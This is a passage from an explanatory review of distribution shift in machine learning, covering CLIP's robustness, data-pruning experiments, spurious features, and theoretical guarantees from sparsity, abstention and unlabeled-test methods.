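Such models used to be rare. Andreassen and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 204 ImageNet models in which only a handful had any effective robustness. Most of that handful had been pretrained on much larger datasets, but most models pretrained that way had no effective robustness.

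The best-known exception was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP can classify a photo without any training on the task (*zero-shot*) by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the best match. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that one version scored 63.4% on ordinary ImageNet photos and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same kinds of objects. A model trained only on ImageNet would be expected to score roughly 14% on the drawings, even if it scored 68% on the photos.

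A model can gain effective robustness without training on captions. Andreassen and colleagues took an image classifier that Google had pretrained on its own huge collection of labeled images and applied it to ImageNet by matching the two sets of labels. It had about as much effective robustness as CLIP.

They also followed pretrained models through *fine-tuning*, further training on data for a particular task. Effective robustness rose and then fell, even as accuracy on both familiar and shifted data kept improving. By the end it had vanished on ImageNet-V2, though some remained on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. None of the remedies they tried kept it high in the most accurate models. When their effective robustness peaked, the pretrained models correctly classified 10% of the images that every other model in the comparison got wrong, so they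 had learned something ordinary training did not provide.

These results are now five years old. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive environments designed to be unfamiliar. A system has to work out each environment's rules and goal by acting in it. People can solve these environments, but the leading AI models scored below 1% at release. Such a score can go out of date quickly. Language models did badly for years on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles in the same series, until OpenAI's o3 scored much higher in December 2024.

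Neither benchmark shows how much pretraining contributes to a score, because developers also train these systems in several other ways. A system in ARC-AGI-3 also sees what its actions do, so it collects data from the new environment before it has to succeed there. The shift theorem applies to a learner that gets no such data. A system that can try a move and observe the result is closer to the learner that finds out the correct label after each guess, for which some guarantees exist. This works well as long as early mistakes do little harm.

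### Taking the familiar images away

CLIP's success on drawings has two possible explanations. Broad data may have given it a better inductive bias, so that it relies on features that still work in styles it has never seen. Or its training data may have contained plenty of drawings, in which case the test wasn't out-of-distribution for CLIP. We can't tell which is right by measuring effective robustness, because drawings count as shifted data if ImageNet contains few of them, whatever the pretraining data contain.

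Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the second explanation in 2023 by retraining CLIP on LAION, a public collection of captioned images from the web. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, compared with 0.04% for the ImageNet training set. For each test drawing, they found the most similar image in ImageNet and deleted every LAION image that was more similar than that. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. By this measure, the remaining images were no closer to the test drawings than ImageNet is.

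| Training data | Accuracy on ImageNet photos | Accuracy on drawings |
|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | 68.7% | 50.2% |
| The same, without the images closest to the test drawings | 68.3% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet only, as predicted by the line | 68.3% | About 14% |

The deletion removed about 5 of CLIP's 36 points of effective robustness. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close similarity to the test images explains only a small part of the advantage, and that the size and diversity of the data help CLIP learn features that generalize better.

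This experiment removed drawings that resembled a particular test image but left millions of other drawings in place. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) therefore tried to remove the whole style. They labeled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous cases, depending mainly on whether the image preserved fine textures. They used most of these labels to train classifiers to sort the rest of the collection. At least 7.9% of LAION, about 16 million images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. Even the most heavily pruned dataset from the 2023 experiments still contained about 12 million renditions.

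They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier had accepted as natural. This model did noticeably worse on renditions, and they conclude that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". Without the classifier's errors, the drop might be larger. Only 95% of the held-out LAION images it accepted as natural really were, so nearly 3 million of the 57 million training images may not be natural.

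"Illusion" is a little too strong, because in the same paper, training on one style does help somewhat with the other. The two experiments also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Suppose that one rule identifies animals by outline and another by texture, and that both work on photos. They can give different answers on drawings, which have outlines but little texture. Captioned drawings of cats and horses are evidence against the texture rule, and a network that uses the same features for all animals can then identify drawings of dogs by outline too. Deleting the drawings of dogs therefore does little harm, but deleting all drawings removes the evidence against the texture rule. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues left open whether CLIP combines styles and objects in this way.

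### New inputs and biased data

Even a model with excellent pretraining usually has to be adapted to a task, and the adaptation data can be misleading. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pretraining helps a model extrapolate beyond the support of that data but doesn't correct for biases within it.

Their reasoning starts from logistic regression, in which a model with weights $w$ predicts a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ from the sign of $w^\top x$. Training minimizes the sum of $\log(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x})$ over the training examples by gradient descent. Each step of gradient descent adds some combination of the training inputs to $w$. If all these inputs lie in a subspace $W$, every step lies in $W$ too, so training never changes the part of $w$ at right angles to $W$. Provided the sum has a minimum and the steps are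 of a suitable size, the final weights are

$$\hat w = w^* + \mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}.$$

Here $w^*$ depends only on the training data, and the second term is the part of the initial weights orthogonal to $W$. Pretraining affects the result only through $w_{\text{init}}$, so it can change the model's answers on inputs outside $W$ but not on inputs in $W$.

In the red pixel example, suppose the first input is the animal's shape, $+1$ for dog-like and $-1$ for cat-like, which matches the animal in 90% of photos. The second input is 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. If every training photo has a red pixel, training moves the first weight to $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, and leaves the second unchanged. If the second weight happened to start at 3, then when the pixel is yellow, the score rises by 3 and the model labels every animal a dog. If pretraining had set that weight to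 0, the model would still be right 90% of the time.

If the pixel does vary in training, and is usually yellow for dogs and red for cats, the training data determine both weights. The pretrained model then relies on the pixel exactly as much as the other model.

Neural networks are not linear, so this result only suggests how they will behave. To test it, Cohen-Wang and colleagues modified ImageNet in four ways and measured the effective robustness of fine-tuned pretrained models.

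| Shift | Are the test inputs outside the training support? | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| A colour tint predicts the label in training but not in the test | No | Close to zero |
| Some classes become more common and others rarer | No | Close to zero |
| A random tint appears only in the test | Yes | Substantial |
| The test photos are upside down | Yes | Substantial |

They also compared 55 pretrained models with 78 models trained from scratch on existing test sets. On ImageNet-V2, the re-collected photos, no pretrained model had an effective robustness above 1.8 points, even though the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion captioned images. On drawings and other renditions, pretraining helped much more with images that looked unlike anything in ImageNet than with images that could have come from it.

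On ImageNet-V2, however, pretraining helped little with either kind. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these photos may be harder rather than unfamiliar, which is plausible but an explanation after the fact. Their rule of thumb therefore identifies shifts on which pretraining can help, but does not guarantee that it will.

The most useful of their experiments concerns hair colour in celebrity photos, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole dataset gave it very little effective robustness, measured by its accuracy on whichever combination of sex and hair colour it handled worst. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then made a set of just 64 images: 32 photos of women and a copy of each with the hair colour changed. Fine-tuning on this set made CLIP both accurate and much more robust. The set contained no men, but CLIP's pretraining enabled it to apply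 what it learned from the photos of women to men. Models trained from scratch needed many more such images to reach comparable accuracy.

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) seem to disagree. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, they evaluated more than 100,000 models under single and combined shifts, many of which involved a spurious feature. Pretraining on ImageNet raised the average accuracy of every training method. For four standard types of network, the average rose from 57.3% to 80.7% on datasets with artificial shifts, and from 51.0% to 67.0% on wildlife photos, satellite images and tissue slides.

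The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Jeon and colleagues measured accuracy, which can rise on shifted data just because it rises everywhere. Effective robustness subtracts that general improvement. The training data used by Jeon and colleagues also included 1% of counterexamples to each spurious correlation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on language in which pretrained models generalized better from a few such counterexamples. Pretraining can help a model use evidence against a shortcut if the data contain any. Spurious features were still the hardest kind of shift Jeon and colleagues tested, and adding other shifts to them barely lowered accuracy further.

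### Where pretrained models still fail

Jeon and colleagues also tested seven models zero-shot, from CLIP to GPT-4o. The models averaged 82.3% on the datasets with artificial shifts but only 32.2% on the wildlife photos, satellite images and tissue slides. The second group of tasks is harder in other ways and the models had no training on either group, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of a shift. But on the tissue slides, where the task is only to detect whether there is a tumour, CLIP scored 50.0%, the same as guessing, and GPT-4o reached at most 58.1%. Results also depended on the wording of the prompt, which moved one model's accuracy at naming simple shapes between 49% and 86%.

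Models that answer questions about images also rely on spurious features. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from 55,911 multiple-choice questions, of which GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. They looked for errors caused by a misleading feature, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene, and checked them with generated images that did or didn't contain the feature. This left 124 questions, on which all 15 models they tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The best scored 37.9%, although the 15 models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

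The below-chance scores are partly a result of how the benchmark was made. Its questions come from GPT-4o's errors, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes. The 124 questions are about one in 450 of the original set, though the true share of such questions may be higher because GPT-4o did the first round of screening and could have missed cases. The benchmark therefore shows that models still use shortcuts after broad pretraining, but it is weak evidence of how often those shortcuts cause errors. None of the 15 models tested is among today's strongest.

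Targeted training helped much more than a warning in the prompt. After fine-tuning on generated images with some kinds of misleading feature, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B improved from 35.2% to 78.4% on kinds it had not seen. Its overall performance fell by 14%, which suggests that the shortcuts are often useful.

Pretraining on data from the right field doesn't guarantee robustness either. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of turning satellite and aerial images into features for a classifier. Eight came from pretraining on satellite or aerial images, seven from pretraining on ordinary photos, and one used random filters. Average accuracy was 84% on clean images, but with simulated clouds it fell to 34% at the third of five severity levels and 15% at the fifth. The models pretrained on satellite or aerial images were no more stable than the others.

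Some of this loss is unavoidable, because at the fifth level the clouds cover the whole image. A good model should become less confident as clouds hide more of the image, but almost all the models became overconfident, especially the satellite models. On two datasets where all models received the same colour channels, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy at the third level was 44 percentage points for the satellite models and 25 for those pretrained on ordinary photos. On clean images, it was about 2 points for both groups. Methods that estimate accuracy from a model's confidence could therefore be badly wrong on cloudy images, even if the model is well calibrated on clean ones.

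The results for tabular data are milder. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine pretrained models on loan repayment, lead in children's blood and voter turnout. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. They report that scores fell by 0.003 to 0.060 under shift. Models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on shifted data, and none departed from this trend as CLIP did.

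These drops are small, but the study ran no models without pretraining for comparison, so it can't show whether pretraining helped. It also says that every model got worse under shift while reporting that a few got slightly better, and it counts one model as pretrained on real data but describes that model's training data as synthetic. Its claim that the type of pretraining data makes little difference to robustness therefore needs a better test.

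### Which inputs count as new

The whole-number example from the shift theorem helps explain this mixed record. Broad pretraining is like adding many more numbers to the training data. A single labeled even number among them settles the choice between "always 0" and "1 on even numbers". But if the data include every number up to a million, all labeled 0, then "always 0" and "1 on every number above a million" fit equally well, and the choice between them still depends on the learner's inductive bias.

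Something similar happened with CLIP. LAION contained enough drawings for a model trained on it to learn which features work on drawings, so drawings were no longer a new domain for that model. Adding data solves the problem for the inputs the data cover, and a developer who can anticipate a shift should often do it. The theorem doesn't apply to a learner whose data already distinguish the candidate rules, but it still applies to inputs on which rules that fit all the data disagree, however much data the learner has.

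Pretraining also affects what a model does with those inputs, often for the better, as the logistic-regression result shows. Whether it helps with a particular task depends on how the pretraining data relate to that task. Zhai (2025) makes this condition explicit in *Contextures*, where pretraining learns the association between an input and a second variable, which for CLIP is the caption. He proves that a model which captures as much of this association as possible provides the best features for all tasks *compatible* with it. Captions are an obvious source of information for naming everyday objects, but presumably a much worse one for finding tumours in tissue slides, which would explain why CLIP did no better than guessing. Compatibility is an assumption about the new task, and a larger model or more data of the same kind doesn't make it true. Most of Zhai's theory also assumes that the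 distribution of inputs stays fixed.

For some shifts, the relevant data don't exist yet. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a pretrained climate model on simulations of the years 1850 to 2014 and tested it on scenarios up to 2100. The pretrained model had the lowest error of the three models compared, but its error for rainfall rose by up to 8.4% in the extreme scenarios. This is weak evidence, because all three models had several times the error of good models, even on the historical period.

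Their reason for using only historical data matters more than the result. Many climate models learn from simulations that already include future scenarios, so testing them on those scenarios doesn't test them on anything new. Training on simulated futures is still sensible, because it is the only way to expose a model to future conditions in advance. But it prepares the model for the real future only as far as the simulators are accurate, and we have no observations from 2100 to check them against.

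## Which assumptions yield a guarantee

Even with more data and bigger models, a guarantee requires an assumption about how new inputs relate to old ones. With such an assumption, a guarantee is often possible, and researchers have proved several. Most of the results below also assume that the same rule labels the training and test inputs, and that the learner's class of candidate rules contains that rule.

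### Overlap

In the earlier example, people over eighty make up 10% of patients at the first hospital and 40% at the second. No group of patients is more than four times as common at the second hospital as at the first. A rule that misdiagnoses 5% of patients at the second hospital therefore misdiagnoses at least 1.25% at the first, and enough training data will reveal its errors.

Aaronson and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. They use the *weight ratio*, which Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner introduced in 2012:

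$$\rho(\epsilon) = \inf_{E:\,Q(E)\ge \epsilon}\frac{P(E)}{Q(E)}.$$

Here $P$ is the training distribution, $Q$ is the test distribution, and $E$ ranges over all sets of inputs with a test probability of at least $\epsilon$. For the hospitals, the worst set contains only patients over eighty, so the ratio is 1/4. If the class of rules has VC dimension $d$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every rule in it that fits $m$ training examples has a test error of at most $\epsilon$, provided that

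$$m \;\ge\; \frac{C\,d}{\epsilon\,\rho(\epsilon)}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\,\epsilon\,\rho(\epsilon)}$$

for some constant $C$. A ratio of 1/4 therefore costs slightly more than four times as much data. For a simple list of 1,000 rules, about 230 examples are enough to bring the error below 5% with 99% probability when there is no shift, and about 920 are enough for the second hospital.

The guarantee can still hold when a few test inputs are new. Suppose that 1% of test inputs are of a kind that training never produces, and the rest follow the training distribution. Then $\rho(5\%)$ is about 0.81, because any set that makes up 5% of the test distribution consists mostly of familiar inputs. But $\rho(1\%)$ is 0, so no amount of data guarantees an error below 1%. Aaronson and colleagues say that overlap doesn't cover most of the cases people care about, since the test distribution often includes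 many inputs that never occurred in training.

An engineer with unlabeled records from both hospitals can check how much the age groups overlap by counting. Checking overlap is much harder for photos or text. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) points out that the number of samples needed to test whether two distributions are close grows exponentially with the number of features, even in simple cases.

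### Sparsity and "grue"

Aaronson and colleagues' main result lets the two distributions differ completely, as long as they agree on the features that matter. A rule is *$k$-sparse* if it uses at most $k$ of the $n$ input features. Suppose the true rule is $k$-sparse, and let $d$ be the VC dimension of the rules one can build from any fixed choice of $k$ features. After a number of training examples of order

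$$m \approx \frac{d + k\log n}{\epsilon},$$

ignoring a logarithmic factor, every $k$-sparse rule that fits the data very probably has an error of at most $\epsilon$ on every test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features that the true rule and the learned rule use. All other features can change in any way.

The term $k \log n$ accounts for not knowing which $k$ of the $n$ features matter. There are fewer than $n^k$ ways to choose them, and the logarithm of $n^k$ is $k \log n$. For $k = 10$, the term is about 69 with a thousand features and about 138 with a million, so a thousandfold increase in irrelevant features only doubles it.

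The joint distribution of the features has to match between training and test, not just the distribution of each feature. Suppose two features are always equal in training, each being 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and the correct label is the value of the first. A learner may use the second feature instead, since it fits the training data equally well. If the two features are independent in the test distribution, each is still 1 half the time, but the learned rule is wrong on half of the inputs.

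The condition also includes the features of the learned rule, because a learner can add a feature it doesn't need. In the red-pixel example, a learner can express the reversed rule only if it can use two features. If it picks that rule, the theorem gives no guarantee about yellow photos.

Aaronson and colleagues propose this as an answer to Goodman's puzzle. In their version, an object is *grue* if it is green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter, and *bleen* if it is blue until then and green thereafter. Every emerald anyone has examined was both green and grue, so "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they imply different colors for emeralds in 2031.

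Goodman argued that whether a color's definition mentions a date depends on which color words a person grew up with. Most people would say grue is more complicated than green because its definition mentions a date, but people who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue until January 1, 2030, and bleen thereafter".

Before learning starts, Aaronson and colleagues fix the two features that describe each input. These are the time $t$ and the kind of stone $e$, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The learner predicts whether the stone is green (1) or blue (0). The ordinary rule predicts $e$. The grue rule predicts $e$ before 2030 and $1-e$ afterwards, so a learner restricted to one feature rejects it because it uses both.

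This works only if someone has chosen the features and labels well. Suppose a jeweller records the same stones as grue (1) or bleen (0). Every label so far is the same as before, but the rule $e$ now predicts that emeralds will stay grue, which means they will turn blue in 2030. The rule under which they stay green also needs the time, so preferring the rule with fewer features now gives the wrong prediction.

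Aaronson and colleagues defend their vocabulary by arguing that experience always comes through distinguished features, such as the channels of sight and hearing. This view is sensible, since a light sensor can tell green from blue on its own but would need a clock to detect grue. But it is a claim about the world, which the theorem assumes rather than proves.

For neural networks, it is less obvious which features a rule should be sparse in. A rule for recognizing cats in photos uses thousands of pixels, so it isn't sparse in pixels. It may be sparse in the features that the network's later layers compute, but those features are learned in training and may respond differently to new kinds of input.

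A second version of the theorem covers rules that depend on a few directions in the input space, so the choice of axes no longer matters, but it needs far more data. With a million input features, even rules that apply a threshold along a single direction have a VC dimension of at least a million, compared with a search term of 138 for ten named features.

The guarantee also weakens if no rule in the class is perfect. Let $\mathrm{opt}$ be the lowest training error of any rule in the class, and let $\lambda$ be the lowest sum of training error and test error that any single rule achieves. If $r$ is a lower bound on the weight ratio for the relevant features, the test error is at most

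$$\frac{\mathrm{opt} + \lambda}{r} + \epsilon.$$

With $\mathrm{opt} = 2\%$, $\lambda = 5\%$ and $r = 1/4$, this is 28% plus $\epsilon$. Calculating $\lambda$ requires labels for the test inputs, because $\lambda$ includes errors on them.

Aaronson and colleagues also tried sparsity on census data from 2024. They trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000, using data from 81,451 people in California, and tested the models on data from 58,797 people in Texas. A penalty controlled how many of the data's 711 columns each model used. The table gives the average of two accuracies, one for people who earned more than $50,000 and one for people who earned less.

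| Columns the model used | Held-out people in California | People in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The models with 102 and 702 columns did almost equally well in California, so an engineer with only Californian data would have had no reason to prefer the smaller one. In Texas, the smaller model was ahead by more than nine points. Some of the columns added to the larger model had distributions that differed more between the two states. This fits the theory but doesn't confirm it. Aaronson and colleagues point out that they compared columns one at a time rather than jointly, and that nobody knows which features the true rule uses.

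### A fixed order of difficulty

*Length generalization* means training on short inputs and succeeding on longer ones. A model can learn five-digit addition perfectly and still fail on six-digit numbers. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) works out how long the training inputs must be to guarantee length generalization.

The simplest case is the finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. Yang and colleagues report a bound of $2q-2$ for automata with at most $q$ states. A learner that has seen the labels of all strings up to that length can identify the automaton and then label strings of any length. For ten states, the learner needs the labels of all 524,286 strings of 0s and 1s up to length 18. For twenty states, it needs about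 550 billion labels, for strings up to length 38.

The guarantee depends on the assumed number of states. Suppose the true automaton accepts exactly the strings that contain three 1s in a row, which takes four states. Someone who assumes that two states are enough will train on strings of up to two symbols and see only rejections. An automaton that rejects everything fits these data, so the learner has no evidence that the assumption is false.

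The guarantee is also proved for a particular learner, which outputs the simplest rule that fits the data. Chen and colleagues prove that if any learner has such a guarantee for a class of rules, this one does too. They acknowledge that real transformers learn by gradient descent, which is much harder to analyse, and that finding the simplest rule is intractable in general. Even finding the smallest automaton that fits the data is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

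For more expressive rules, the bound can be impossible to compute. One example is the class of linear context-free grammars, which can describe some kinds of nesting. No program can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of such a grammar. If one could, it could also decide whether any two of these grammars are equivalent by comparing them on all strings up to that length, and no program can decide this. For some simple programs that compile into one-layer transformers, however, the required length grows at most with the square of the numerical precision.

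The 2026 shift theorem implies that a bound for one ordering doesn't carry over to another. All strings of up to two symbols are enough to distinguish "reject everything" from "accept any string that contains a 1", but a million strings containing only 0s are not. Yang and colleagues apply this point to orderings by recursion depth, theorem difficulty and planning horizon. For example, a model with a guarantee for longer strings may have no guarantee for longer plans.

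A developer can easily check that the training data contain every short string, but will find it much harder to know whether the true rule is simple enough or whether only string length will change after deployment.

### Permission to abstain

The shift theorem assumes that the learner must answer every input. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) drop this requirement in *Beyond Perturbations* and prove a guarantee for any pair of training and test distributions.

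Suppose a drug works only within some unknown range of doses. In the training data, doses of 40, 50 and 60 milligrams worked, while 20 and 90 did not. A learner can answer "works" from 40 to 60, answer "doesn't work" at 20 or below and at 90 or above, and abstain on all other doses. It will never be wrong, whatever doses come up later.

Suppose that no dose in the training data worked. The effective range, if there is one, must lie in a single region, either between two neighbouring training doses or beyond the lowest or highest one. If the learner is given the new doses in advance, but not their results, it can abstain in every region that contains more than five of them and answer "doesn't work" everywhere else, making at most five mistakes.

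For general classes of rules, Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches for another rule in the class that agrees with the classifier on the training inputs but disagrees on many of the new ones, and abstains wherever the two differ. It repeats this until it finds no such rule. The true rule is in the class and agrees with the classifier on almost all training inputs. If the classifier were still wrong on many of the remaining new inputs, the true rule would meet the search's criteria, so the search would not have stopped.

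With $n$ training examples and $n$ unlabeled test inputs, the method guarantees that the share of inputs from the training distribution on which it abstains, plus the share of test inputs it answers wrongly, is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is again the VC dimension. Without a shift, the error would be of order $d/n$. For $d = 100$ and a million examples, these are 1% and 0.01%, ignoring constants and logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better than $\sqrt{d/n}$ in general.

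The guarantee sets no fixed limit on how often the method abstains on the *new* inputs. If these have nothing in common with the training inputs, the method may abstain on all of them. The error rate also counts wrong answers as a share of all test inputs, including those the method abstains on. If a classifier abstains on 95% of all inputs and wrongly answers another 1%, its error rate is 1%, but one in five of the answers it gives is wrong.

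In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters and then mixed capitals into the test set. A version of their method was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals. They also warn against using abstention as an excuse for unrepresentative data. If a system mostly abstains on people with dark skin because its training photos contained few of them, collecting more photos of them is better.

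*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends abstention to systems that learn to act by imitating an expert and can hand control back to them. It states that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either structural assumptions or allowing the system to decline to choose an action in some situations.

### Tests on unlabeled inputs

By far the most common way to bound a classifier's error under shift, according to *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024), uses some distance between the training and test distributions. All known algorithms for computing the usual distances take exponential time, even for simple classes of rules. Klivans and colleagues avoid computing them. Their learner receives labeled training inputs and unlabeled test inputs, and either rejects the whole task or accepts it and returns a classifier. It must meet two conditions with high probability:

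- *Soundness*: if it accepts, the classifier has a low error on the test distribution.
- *Completeness*: if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could meet the soundness condition by always rejecting.

One version works for rules that split a plane with a straight line through the origin and label the two sides differently. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly in all directions and determine the line's angle to within one degree either way. The labels are then uncertain only in two opposite wedges, which contain about 1.1% of the training inputs. The learner can accept the test inputs if few of them fall in the wedges, but should reject them if 30% do.

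Another version calculates the average of every product of up to $k$ features on the test inputs, and rejects if any average is far from its training value. For 100 features and $k = 4$, there are about 4.6 million such averages. If all of them are close, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and classifies inputs by the polynomial's sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average is about the same on training and test inputs when the averages of the products are. The method assumes that the true rule lies between two polynomials that are close to each other on the training distribution.

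These methods make no assumptions about the test inputs, but their efficient versions need training inputs that follow a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, and photos and text don't. The learner may also reject test inputs after a harmless shift, because it is guaranteed to accept them only when there is no shift.

The most important limit is that these methods cannot detect a change in the labels alone. Suppose a hospital lowers the cutoff for diagnosing high blood pressure. The new patients look exactly like the old ones, so completeness requires the learner to accept, and the classifier is wrong about everyone between the two cutoffs. Klivans and colleagues prove that no such method can guarantee an error below the order of $\lambda$, the lowest sum of training and test error from the sparsity bound.

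*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how to turn a method that accepts or rejects a whole task into one that abstains on single inputs. The new method abstains on a share of order $\eta$ of ordinary inputs, where the user chooses $\eta$, and its error is of order $\lambda/\eta$, where $\lambda$ measures the mismatch between the old and new labels. If $\lambda$ is 1%, then $\eta = 10\%$ makes both rates about 10%, ignoring constants. Even a slight mismatch can therefore lead to many errors or abstentions.

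Both kinds of method need a batch of test inputs, but a system that must flag unfamiliar inputs as they arrive has only its training inputs to go by. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that this is possible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs always lie at least some known distance apart, or if the two don't overlap and either kind has a sufficiently smooth distribution. Lack of overlap alone isn't enough, because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between them.

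If the distance condition holds, so that unfamiliar inputs are always more than one centimetre from familiar ones, a detector that accepts an input exactly when it is within one centimetre of a training input will never accept an unfamiliar one. It may still flag familiar inputs by mistake. If the familiar inputs lie in a square with sides of ten centimetres, the square can be divided into 225 cells, each small enough that a single training input in it makes the detector accept the whole cell. With 10,000 training inputs, the detector then flags fewer than 1% of familiar inputs on average.

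The same count in 100 dimensions gives about $10^{200}$ cells, so the argument is useless there unless real data occupy a tiny part of the space. Garov and Chaudhuri think that practical detectors may work because real data have helpful properties of this sort. That is plausible, but to have a guarantee, an engineer would have to know that the next unfamiliar input will also be far from the familiar data.

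### A limited worst case

One can assume a limit on how strong hidden changes are, rather than ruling them out or allowing any change. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) does this for language models.

They want to know a model's average loss on new texts when they have labels only for old ones. A standard method gives more weight to old texts that resemble the new ones and combines the result with a prediction of the loss. The method can only use what a numerical representation of the texts captures. It leaves out facts that aren't in the text, such as who wrote it, and anything in the text that the representation loses. Lin and colleagues add a margin for these omitted variables:

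$$\text{worst-case loss} = \text{adjusted estimate} + \rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu.$$

The data determine $\sigma$, the typical error in predicting the loss from the representation, and $\nu$, which is 1 if the representation shows no shift and grows as the shift does. The user has to choose the other three numbers (this $\rho$ is unrelated to the weight ratio):

- $C_Y^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in the loss that the omitted variables would explain.
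- $C_D^2$ is the relative increase in the average squared weight if the weights took the omitted variables into account.
- $\rho$ is the correlation between the omitted variables' effects on the loss and on the weights. (The paper defines it as the squared correlation, but the formula needs the correlation itself.)

The formula multiplies these numbers because an omitted variable biases the estimate only if it affects both the loss and the shift. Suppose the adjusted estimate is an error rate of 20%, $\sigma$ is 0.4 and $\nu$ is 1.5. If the omitted variables would explain 10% of the remaining variation in the loss and raise the average squared weight by 25%, then with $\rho = 1$ the margin is about 9.5 percentage points, and the worst-case error rate is about 29.5%.

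Lin and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on MATH, a set of competition problems that they expected the model to have seen in training. They compared MATH with two altered sets, one that changed only surface details such as the numbers and another that changed the underlying logic. The adjusted estimates were too optimistic for both sets. For the bound to reach the true result, the omitted variables had to be much stronger when the logic had changed than when only surface details had.

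The measured shift also depended on which model supplied the representation. With older, simpler models such as BERT, $\nu^2$ was close to 1 for the problems with altered logic, so almost no shift showed up, but one did with GPT-4.1. A comparison of unlabeled inputs can therefore look reassuring just because the representation doesn't capture the difference.

Lin and colleagues also trained models to minimize the worst case. This improved results on new data up to a point, but too much caution made them worse. The best value of $\rho C_Y C_D$ was about 0.8 for rating the emotional tone of sentences but only about 0.06 for detecting hate speech, and finding these values required test labels. When no test labels are available, they suggest hiding some known features, measuring the effect, and using it as a guide to the strength of the unknown features. The bound holds only if the unknown features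 are no stronger than the user assumes. It also requires overlap, so it doesn't cover kinds of text that could never have occurred in the old data.

### Are these assumptions any better than trust in benchmarks?

A critic could object that developers who trust a theorem instead of a benchmark still rely on an assumption they often can't verify. They no longer have to assume that the next shift will resemble the ones in the benchmark, but they do have to assume that the true rule is sparse, or that the labeling rule hasn't changed.

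The objection is right about the labeling rule, since no amount of unlabeled data would have revealed the hospital's new cutoff for high blood pressure. Several of the theorems also make assumptions that are less believable than a good benchmark record, such as that inputs follow a bell curve or that the learner always finds the simplest rule. A developer who has already done a hundred similar deployments can reasonably trust that record more than a theorem of this kind.

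But with an explicit assumption, the developer knows what to check and which data to collect. If the developer is worried about the pixel, one labeled yellow photo is enough to decide between the two rules. If the concern is the labeling rule in general, a small random sample of labeled test inputs can bound the error rate. When a classifier gets all 59 inputs in such a sample right, its error rate on the test distribution is below 5% with 95% confidence, whatever the shift. And if only very strong omitted variables would change a decision, specialists can discuss whether variables that strong are likely. They have nothing comparable to discuss when they see only a benchmark score, although the benchmark's users could also write down which future shifts they expect it to represent.

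A more serious difficulty is that even unlabeled test inputs may not exist before a system is in use. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, illustrates this with financial markets that alternate between calm and crisis. If a model's error is 5% in calm periods and 25% in crises, and crises rise from 10% of the data to 40%, its average error rises by 6 percentage points. Past data can show how calm and crisis periods differ, but may not show how common crises will be. In 25 years of stock-index data, a penalty based on the share of crises that followed had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the models' losses in performance, while an estimate from the training data alone had no significant correlation.

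The table shows which parts of each assumption a developer can check once unlabeled test inputs are available.

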